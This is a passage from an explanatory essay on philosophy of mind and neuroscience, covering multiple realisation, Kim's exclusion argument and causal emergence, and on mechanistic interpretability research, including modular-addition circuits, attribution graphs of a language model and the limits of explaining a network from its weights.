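| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty for complicated weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

On harder tasks, the networks' activity changed in more similar ways, even though their weights differed more. A network that remembers three channels has to distinguish eight combinations of signals, which limits how its activity can develop, but many sets of weights can meet that requirement. This fits the view that the best explanation is at the level of dynamics, but it doesn't support the expectation that every network has the same weight-by-weight explanation.

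The last column supports Shapiro. Huang and colleagues counted networks as equivalent if they did about equally well in training, but the networks could behave differently in longer trials. Some of what looked like one behaviour with several mechanisms was several behaviours that the training task hadn't separated.

The shared dynamics may also come partly from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity similar to that of earlier ones. Networks trained in the usual way often hold a memory in a steady pattern of activity, but those trained with this method tended to hold it in a changing pattern, and they sometimes did better under difficult conditions they hadn't met in training. So even when networks trained in the usual way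 all solve a task alike, other solutions may exist.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Multiple realisation might make it useful to talk about beliefs and desires without making them causes. Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that they can't be causes in addition to physical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* uses the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one, and presents the problem as a conflict between four principles:

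1. **Mental causation.** Some events have mental causes, as when Jennie's desire makes her eat the peach.
2. **Physical completeness.** Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The activity of Jennie's neurons and muscles is enough to move her arm.
3. **Irreducibility.** The mental cause is distinct from the physical one.
4. **Exclusion.** No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning each set fire to the same house.

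Each principle has some support. Davidson defended the first by pointing out that people can have one reason for an action but do it for another. A student might want to impress the teacher, yet ask a question only because she wants to know the answer. It is hard to say what makes curiosity her real reason unless reasons can be causes. The conservation of energy and the record of neuroscience support the second principle. If some physical events are random, the principle can be restated to say that physical events fix the probabilities of what follows. Multiple realisation is one of the main reasons to believe the third.

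The fourth rules out the simple compromise of counting Jennie's desire as a second, separate cause, like the match and the lightning. Those two are independent, but her desire supervenes on her brain. If all this is right, her neurons leave no causal role for the desire.

One way to resolve the conflict is to give up one of the principles. Descartes would reject physical completeness, and an epiphenomenalist, who thinks mental events have no effects, would reject mental causation. A reductionist rejects irreducibility. If Jennie's desire is the activity in her brain, there is only one cause, and it is both mental and physical.

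The argument may also rule out neurons as causes. A neuron's firing depends on its molecules much as the desire is supposed to depend on neurons. If physical completeness and exclusion rule out the desire as a cause, it isn't obvious why they don't rule out the neuron too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether the problem would extend to biology, geology and economics.

### Yablo and Woodward on causes

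Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that a cause should be proportionate to its effect, containing enough to bring it about but no irrelevant detail. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked too, so the triangle's being red is the better candidate for the cause. Red and scarlet don't compete, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo thought that a mental state relates to its physical basis in a similar way. Jennie's exact pattern of firing may contain much that made no difference to whether she ate the peach, while her wanting it contains what mattered.

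This argument is persuasive about explanation, but it less clearly settles what the causes are. The triangle's scarlet colour did start the chain of events in the pigeon's eye. The proportionate cause also depends on which effect is being explained. The exact shade may matter if the question is why the pigeon pecked with a certain force or 300 milliseconds after seeing the triangle. Likewise, the precise firing in Jennie's brain may be the right explanation of why her fingers closed when they did.

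On James Woodward's account, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention that changes X would change Y, provided that it affects Y only through X. In 2008 he applied this to recordings from monkeys planning to reach for a target. A program could read the intended target from the firing rates of many neurons in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. Many detailed patterns of pulses correspond to the same intention. Replacing one of these patterns with another wouldn't change where the monkey reaches, but replacing it with a pattern for a different intention would. The difference in intention, rather than in the detailed pattern, therefore explains the difference in the reach.

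Exclusion looks weaker on this account, because two descriptions can each identify something that makes a difference. In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies went further, arguing that when the same behaviour would follow from any realisation of an intention, the intention makes the difference, not the particular pattern that realised it. On their definition, the higher-level cause can exclude the lower-level one. Oddly, this means that the pattern that actually sent signals to the monkey's muscles no longer counts as a cause of the reach.

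Michael Baumgartner raised a difficulty for Woodward. To test whether an intention has an effect of its own, an experimenter would normally change it and hold everything else fixed. But if intentions supervene on the brain, nobody can change the intention while holding the brain fixed. Woodward replied that experimenters need to hold fixed only what can vary independently of the cause they are testing. For example, experimenters testing the effect of a gas's temperature don't keep the energy of its molecules constant.

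That rule seems sensible for experiments, but following it means not testing whether the mental state contributes anything beyond its physical basis. The monkey example doesn't require such a contribution either. The program read the intention from neurons, so the higher-level cause in this case is a broad feature of their activity, which a reductionist can accept if they allow parts to be described in groups.

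### Effective information

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013 a way to calculate when a coarser description has stronger causal relations than a finer one. They called their measure effective information. One puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and calculates how much the chosen state reveals about the next one:

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the chosen state)

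H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If there are n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n.

Take a system with four states. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. From D, it always stays there. If we start the system in each state a quarter of the time, the next state is A with probability 3 × ¼ × ⅓ = ¼. The same goes for B and C, and D also has a probability of ¼. The uncertainty about the next state is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

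Knowing the chosen state removes part of this uncertainty. If it was D, none remains. If it was A, B or C, there are still three possibilities, so log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, remain. That happens three quarters of the time, so

EI = 2 − ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Treating A, B and C as one state, G, leaves the system with two states, and it stays in whichever one it starts in. If one chooses G and D equally often, the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and knowing the chosen state removes all of it. The coarse description therefore has an effective information of 1 bit, more than the detailed one. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence. He compares it to sending a message through a noisy channel in a code that makes errors less harmful.

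The usual objection is to the requirement of choosing every state equally often. In the detailed description, this puts the system somewhere in the group A, B and C three quarters of the time. In the coarse one, it does so only half the time. One can repeat the calculation with the same choices for both descriptions:

| How often one chooses the group | Four states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
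| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions now always agree. In this example, the whole gain comes from changing how often one intervenes on D.

Another objection is that grouping the states adds no new cause. The only way to put the system into G is to put it into A, B or C, and the probabilities for those states already imply that G leads to G. Hoel accepts that the coarse description reduces to the detailed one, but argues that the detailed one is worse at showing what causes what. For example, a signal arriving at a neuron can be enough to make it fire without determining which ions cross its membrane.

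Finding the right groups is also a practical problem. *Emergence* (2025), a survey, notes that one must either choose a grouping beforehand or search for the one that maximises effective information. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, but ten states can be grouped in 115,975, and ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 states.

Hoel later tried to show that the result doesn't depend on one measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) compared more than a dozen measures and found that all of them could show causal emergence in a simple model when its changes of state were uncertain enough. Effective information was the most conservative measure.

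*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with two quantities, sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that its effect follows. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would occur without it. For the four states above, the average sufficiency is ½ and the average necessity is ⅚. Hoel adds the two and subtracts 1, which gives a score of ⅓. For the two groups, both quantities are 1, so the score rises to 1. Hoel also now measures what each step adds along a path from finer to coarser descriptions, rather than looking for a single best level, so neurons, groups of neurons and whole brain regions could all contribute.

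Hoel acknowledges that some researchers have criticised distributing interventions evenly across states, but he still does this at each level. If half the interventions in the four-state description are also assigned to the group, its score rises from ⅓ to 0.6. A gap remains because A, B and C are scored on how reliably they lead to a particular one of the three, which gives them low sufficiency, while the group is scored only on whether the system stays in it. The score is useful for choosing a description with reliable causal relations, but it doesn't show that the group does something its members don't.

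### The frog without a detector

Grasso, Albantakis, Lang and Tononi (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, argue that reductionists miss real causes even if they can predict everything. Their example is a simulated frog that eats two kinds of small bug, one on its left and one on its right. A large predator, the super-bug, looks like both small bugs joined together. The frog jumps left for a left-bug, right for a right-bug, and over a super-bug.

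One frog species has three central neurons, one for each kind of bug. When a super-bug appears, the third neuron fires and triggers both of the frog's motor units. The frog would usually jump over the super-bug anyway, because the other two neurons also fire, but the third raises the probability from 0.8 to 1. A second species behaves the same way with only two neurons. A super-bug makes both fire, and together they always trigger the escape.

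Grasso and colleagues say that a reductionist explains each neuron separately. In the two-neuron frog, such an explanation says that the left half of the super-bug causes one neuron to fire and the right half causes the other. It never includes the whole super-bug among the causes, although the frog detects it. They compare this frog with two single-neuron frogs that happen to sit side by side. When a super-bug appears, one jumps left, the other jumps right, and both escape by luck. Explaining each neuron separately treats the pair of frogs and the two-neuron frog alike, but only the two-neuron frog has a mechanism for detecting super-bugs.

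Grasso and colleagues are right that predicting something is different from finding its cause, but their target is a narrow kind of reductionism. Most reductionists also count the interactions between the parts, which differ in the two cases. The two-neuron frog is more reliable when both neurons fire, so what one neuron does changes the effect of the other, whereas two separate frogs have no such connection. An experimenter could detect this by silencing one neuron and measuring what the other does. Grasso and colleagues can reply that the pair of neurons is then a mechanism with its own cause, which is what they wanted to establish. A reductionist can accept that too, since the pair contains only two neurons and the way they work together.

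### Bickle's molecules and Craver's levels

Bickle looks for the causes at a lower level. In 2003 he defended what he called a "ruthlessly reductive" account of neuroscience, in which researchers intervene on molecules and follow the effects up to behaviour. His main example is memory consolidation, which turns a fragile short-term memory into a lasting one. A messenger molecule called cAMP activates an enzyme, which activates CREB, a protein that switches on genes needed for lasting changes in synapses. By altering a single protein in this pathway, experimenters have produced animals that can't form long-term memories but have normal senses, movement, motivation and short-term memory.

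The pathway works similarly in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, whose brains look very different. This is a strong reply to Putnam, who inferred from differences between nervous systems that they probably shared no physical mechanism. They do share one, at least for consolidation, but it was easy to miss at the level of whole brains.

The same molecular pathway can store very different memories, though. Whether a fly learns to avoid one smell or another depends on which synapses the molecules strengthen and where those synapses lead, so a full explanation of its behaviour has to include the circuit.

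Carl Craver's account of mechanisms allows for both higher-level and neural explanations. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), he describes how a mouse learns to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. As the mouse navigates, its hippocampus, a region involved in memory, forms a map of the pool. Forming the map involves strengthening synapses in the hippocampus, which in turn involves receptors at those synapses opening and letting calcium into the cell. What happens at each lower level is part of what happens at the level above.

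Craver tests whether something is a working part by checking whether changing it changes the behaviour, and vice versa. Blocking the receptors makes the mouse worse at learning where the platform is, and having the mouse learn this changes what happens in its hippocampus. A part that passes only one of these tests might be incidental, like a heart that beats faster while the mouse swims.

On this view, the receptors are among the parts that make up the map, so the two do not compete as causes of the mouse's route. Kim's exclusion principle would apply only if the map were something separate. Craver rejects Bickle's preference for the lowest level, but his account is still reductionist in the broad sense because it explains the whole by its organised parts. The most useful level depends on the question. Someone designing a drug to improve memory needs to know about the receptors, but explaining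 why the mouse turned left requires knowing where its map placed the platform.

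## How much of a trained network has been explained from its parameters?

Craver's test for a working part is to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. In a mouse, a drug that blocks one kind of receptor may affect other things too, and the mouse is never in quite the same state twice. Anyone with the files of an artificial network can change just one weight and run the same input again with the same random numbers, so any difference in the output must come from that weight. They can also delete all but a small part of the network and see what that part does alone.

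Jonas and Kording's study of a chip showed that access to a system's wiring does not by itself explain its behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour through the computations inside it. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeat the AI researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which means recovering the programmer's steps from code that only a machine can easily follow. But a network's weights come from training, not from a programmer, so nobody knows beforehand whether there are readable steps to recover.

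### Why single neurons are poor units of explanation

The obvious first step is to find out what each neuron responds to, and this sometimes works. For example, in networks that classify images, researchers found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections to neurons that respond to more complex shapes. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept a neuron of its own. Instead, each concept has a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A pattern that stands for something identifiable is called a feature. Two neurons are enough for three features:

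| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The test for a feature multiplies each neuron's activity by that feature's entry in the table and adds the results. When only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a unit that ignores negative totals will detect A correctly. But the first neuron's activity changes for all three features, so no single label fits it. The arrangement works badly when features occur together. If B and C are both present, the neurons' activities are −1 and 0, and the test gives only 0.5 for each of them. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most things a text might mention.

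Researchers separate the features by training a second network on the activity of the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews two common types. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and is trained to rebuild the original activity from that list. A transcoder uses a similar list to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Each number measures one candidate feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that make the number largest.

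Researchers choose the length of the list, and their choice affects the result. A longer list may split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right.

### How a small network adds

The fullest explanation of a trained network so far is probably still an early one, of a network that does only one kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, totals wrap round after 112, as hours do after 12.

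The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but failed on the others, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, which it could not have done from memorised answers alone. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers round a circle and adds their angles. On a clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so 10 plus 3 gives 1.

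The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 10, the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87. For 3, they are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees.

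The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which it can calculate from the same cosines and sines. In the clock example, the correct answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2 o'clock, score 0.87, and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the correct answer would score more than 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, a total of 5. If all five circles count equally, an answer that is one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on them, a total of about −2.

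### Testing the explanation

The first evidence was that activity throughout the network rises and falls in regular waves as the input numbers increase. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the numbers that represent the inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

The researchers then examined the 512 neurons in the middle layer. For 433 of them, a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the formulas' values, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its answers were as accurate as before.

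Deleting parts of the computation gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The explanation had therefore identified what the network needed. It meets the standard set by the explanation of the knee jerk, because it lets us predict what will happen when someone changes the mechanism.

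Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also look for it at earlier stages of training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and was in place by about 9,400, when the network was still failing on new pairs. Accuracy on them rose only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Someone who tested only the network's answers would have thought it found the method suddenly. But the researchers could not predict when accuracy would rise.

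### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same task often work in different ways, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much each could use attention, the mechanism that sets how much information a transformer takes from each part of its input. With ordinary attention, the networks tended to add angles as described above, which the researchers called the Clock algorithm. With attention fixed so that both numbers always counted equally, the networks tended to use another method, called Pizza.

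A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock method lacks. The midpoint of two opposite points on the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, is the centre. The centre has no direction, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A Pizza network therefore gives the correct answer a lower score when its two inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention but not in the one with ordinary attention. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

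Pizza networks make up for the weakness by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 33% of sums right when the researchers left it with only one circle, 91% with three, and 100% with all six.

Both algorithms require the numbers to be arranged in circles, and most of the networks didn't arrange them that way. Among the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% did, and the share was about 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later analysis. So even for modular addition, the 2023 explanations covered only some of the networks that learned it.

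### Deriving a layer from its weights

A Pizza network has to double the angle of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the network and established that its middle layer does this, but they did not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, noted that Nanda and colleagues had left the same layer unexplained in their own network.

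In Yip and colleagues' account of the Pizza network, each neuron in the layer has a preferred direction, φ. The closer the midpoint's direction, s, is to φ, the more active the neuron becomes, and it is silent if the two are more than 90 degrees apart. The neuron then raises the scores of answers whose angle, t, is close to 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons, with preferred directions spread evenly round the circle, their total effect on an answer would be

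∫ ReLU[cos(s − φ)] cos(t − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(t − 2s)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and the integral runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest when t is twice s, so the layer favours the answer at double the midpoint's angle. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each one contributes a thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

Yip and colleagues calculated from the weights how far the rectangles might be from the true area, which gave them a limit on the layer's error for all inputs without running any of them. They argued that a description obtained by running every input gives no understanding of how the layer works, because it is no shorter than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. By that standard, this small layer is one of the few cases where researchers have derived from a trained network's parameters what part of it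 does, and also explained why.

### What the different networks share

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

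This method is exact because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other circles are active for other groups, and the correct answer is the number where the groups overlap most. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

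The theory assumes that each neuron uses a single frequency, which was checked in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. If the theory is right, whether two networks have "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes, as it did for the pyloric rhythm. This matters for the field because, as Sawant and Krejčí observe, researchers would have to explain every network from the beginning if networks did not share algorithms.

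Even when all of a network's weights are available, it can look inexplicable because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the method looks simple if the numbers are ordered as powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, where 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition, and multiplies by adding on a circle.

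### One answer from a language model

A language model does far more than one kind of sum, and it has too many possible inputs for anyone to list. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

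A transformer's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained transcoders with a total of 30 million features to replace the MLPs in what they call a replacement model. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. A feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the weight between them. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps leading to a particular output.

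One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated other features that promote naming a capital city. These and the Texas features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

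The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features while activating California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

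The last result is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a fixed link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. Some of the other agreement between graph and model is weaker evidence, because the researchers held activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which forced some effects before that layer to match the graph. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output.

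### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

The replacement model's errors account for some of what remains unexplained. Its features don't reproduce the original activity exactly, so the researchers add the difference back in for each prompt. The corrected model always produces the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the correction, and the matching output is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a replacement without the correction, for a smaller model with 18 layers. Its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's in 50% of cases. They used only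 cases where the original's most likely token was correct but had a probability below 80%, which made the test fairly hard.

The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In one example, the model was given the N and had to complete the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Its features for the other three words led clearly to "DAG", but the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns, where their method couldn't detect it.

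The full graphs are also too large to follow, with up to millions of connections even for short prompts. Cutting the number of features by a factor of ten typically loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group features by hand to produce a diagram with a few boxes labelled "Texas" or "capital", and they acknowledge that the groupings are partly subjective.

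### Explaining the weights, or explaining one run

An attribution graph explains how the model reached one answer, not what its weights do in general. Suppose the weight from a Texas feature to an Austin feature is 0.5. If the Texas feature has an activity of 2, it contributes 1 to the Austin feature. In a prompt about cooking, the weight is the same, but the Texas feature's activity is probably zero, so it would contribute nothing and the graph would omit the connection.

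Researchers could close this gap for modular addition by running the network on all 12,769 inputs. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to run, so any explanation that covers all of them has to come from the weights.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret the weights between features directly and found them harder to interpret than the graphs, probably because of superposition. Features share neurons, so many pairs have a meaningless weight between them, which does little harm if the two features are rarely active together. A graph of a single prompt omits most of these weights because most features are inactive, but a list of all the weights includes them. The researchers did use the weights to explain how the model adds small numbers, which is close to the task that others had already explained in tiny networks.

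Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to follow. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported training small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then isolate circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out particular behaviours. One circuit closed a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. It still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task without it, so the circuit was close to complete for that task. But the tasks were simple, and models with fewer connections were less capable for their size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this method, weight-sparse training, as a way of making models interpretable by design. The method does not by itself explain a model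 that has already been trained in the usual way.

In parameter decomposition, also developed in 2025, researchers look for components that add up to a trained network's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The aim is to divide the weights themselves into mechanisms, whereas a transcoder divides activity into features. The first tests were mostly on toy networks, where the researchers already knew what the components should be. Success there shows that the method can recover a known answer, which is easier than explaining a large model whose mechanisms nobody knows.

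### How much of a deployed model is explained

Nobody has explained a whole commercial language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained their network. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2026, write that people still do not understand how neural networks work. They treat complete mechanistic understanding as a goal of one part of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that most research addresses only parts of the task, such as finding where a model represents one feature or which circuit carries out one behaviour.

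It would be hard to give a percentage because one could count several different things. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they learned something worthwhile about a quarter of the prompts they chose to try, which is different from explaining a quarter of the model, or everything the model did with those prompts. The 50% match between the smaller model and its replacement measures how often their outputs agree, which can happen without anyone understanding the replacement's millions of features. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a small model when Lindsey and colleagues studied it, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

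### Finding mechanisms by studying behaviour

Researchers in this field often contrast their work with studies that only observe what a model does. Williams and colleagues think this contrast is misleading because a search for a mechanism has to begin with a behaviour to explain, which is much the same argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about brains. Behaviour can also narrow down the possible mechanisms, especially when a model makes unusual errors or is given unusual cases.

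The Clock and Pizza networks both got every sum right, so accuracy could not distinguish them. But lower scores for opposite numbers pointed to the Pizza algorithm, and anyone could have found that pattern from the outputs without examining the weights.

Behaviour can also suggest the wrong mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and changing them at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word, because it produces text one token at a time, and the finished couplet would have looked the same if it had.

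Williams and colleagues also reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because, like Craver, they give the lowest level no special status. Both accounts answer only a reductionist who insists on explaining everything at the lowest level, which for a network would mean weight by weight.

Their argument about behaviour is most convincing when applied to how researchers discover mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network was adding, and would have had much more trouble recognising the circles otherwise. But checking a mechanism can depend much less on behaviour than finding it. Once Yip and colleagues had the idea that the neurons were estimating an area, they could calculate the limit on the error from the weights alone.

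## What limits remain when every parameter is known?

Anyone who has the files of a trained network can find out what it does with a particular input by running it. This counts as deriving the output, even if nobody understands how the network produced it. But running the network on every possible input is impractical. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to finish. Running the network may therefore show that it gives a certain answer to some prompt, but can't show that it never gives that answer.

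Answering such questions requires a description of the network that is short enough to reason about but still covers inputs nobody has tried. The circles that explained modular addition are an example. Several mathematical results suggest that for other networks, a description like this may be ambiguous, too hard to compute, too imprecise to prove much, or nonexistent. These results assume that every parameter is known, so more data would not remove the difficulties.

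### Six circuits for one behaviour

For example, a small network might have to detect whether two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, are different. It has four units, P, Q, R and S, and outputs "different" if their contributions add up to more than 0.5. ReLU again turns negative values into zero.

| Contribution | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
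| Q: ReLU(b − a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R: ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S: −2 × ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher looking for the circuit might delete some units and check whether the rest still produce the correct output. P and Q can do the task alone, because P detects a without b and Q detects b without a. R and S can also do it alone, by a different method. R counts the inputs that are on, and S cancels the count when both are on. The network also works with P, R and S, with Q, R and S, with P, Q and S, and with all four. So six of the 16 possible sets of units pass the test.

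Deleting one unit at a time doesn't reveal which circuit is the real one. The network still works if P, Q or R is deleted, but it fails without S because R then contributes 2 when both inputs are on. S therefore looks essential, although P and Q can do the whole task on their own.

A stricter test would require a circuit to reproduce the totals as well as the answers. Only the full set of four units does this, so the ambiguity disappears, but the "circuit" is now the whole network and simplifies nothing. Researchers studying larger networks must also choose between a loose standard that several rival circuits can meet and a very strict one that may rule out every circuit smaller than the network itself.

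Researchers who agree on the components may still disagree about what the components do. Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that many different algorithms can match the same network. In the reverse case, called multiple realisation, many mechanisms produce the same behaviour.

An explanation arguably doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This argument is convincing when the rival accounts agree about the effect of every possible change, since they may then be the same account in different words. In the small network, they disagree. Deleting S does harm, which it wouldn't if the network used only P and Q, and deleting R isn't fatal, which it would be if the network used only R and S. An account that predicts every deletion correctly has to include all four units. Interventions can therefore rule out some rivals, provided that researchers test the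 explanation on changes they didn't use to develop it.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is a widely used definition, based on interventions, of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Suppose a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences first checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

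To test whether the model uses this algorithm, researchers run the model on the sentence but replace part of its internal activity with activity produced by another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. If that part stores who the giver was, the model should now answer "Kristi". The researchers repeat this with many pairs of sentences and count how often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

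To test a causal abstraction of a network, researchers first have to decide which part of the network's activity to replace. Because of superposition, that part may not correspond to particular neurons. They therefore train a map that converts the neurons' activity into a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers, and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

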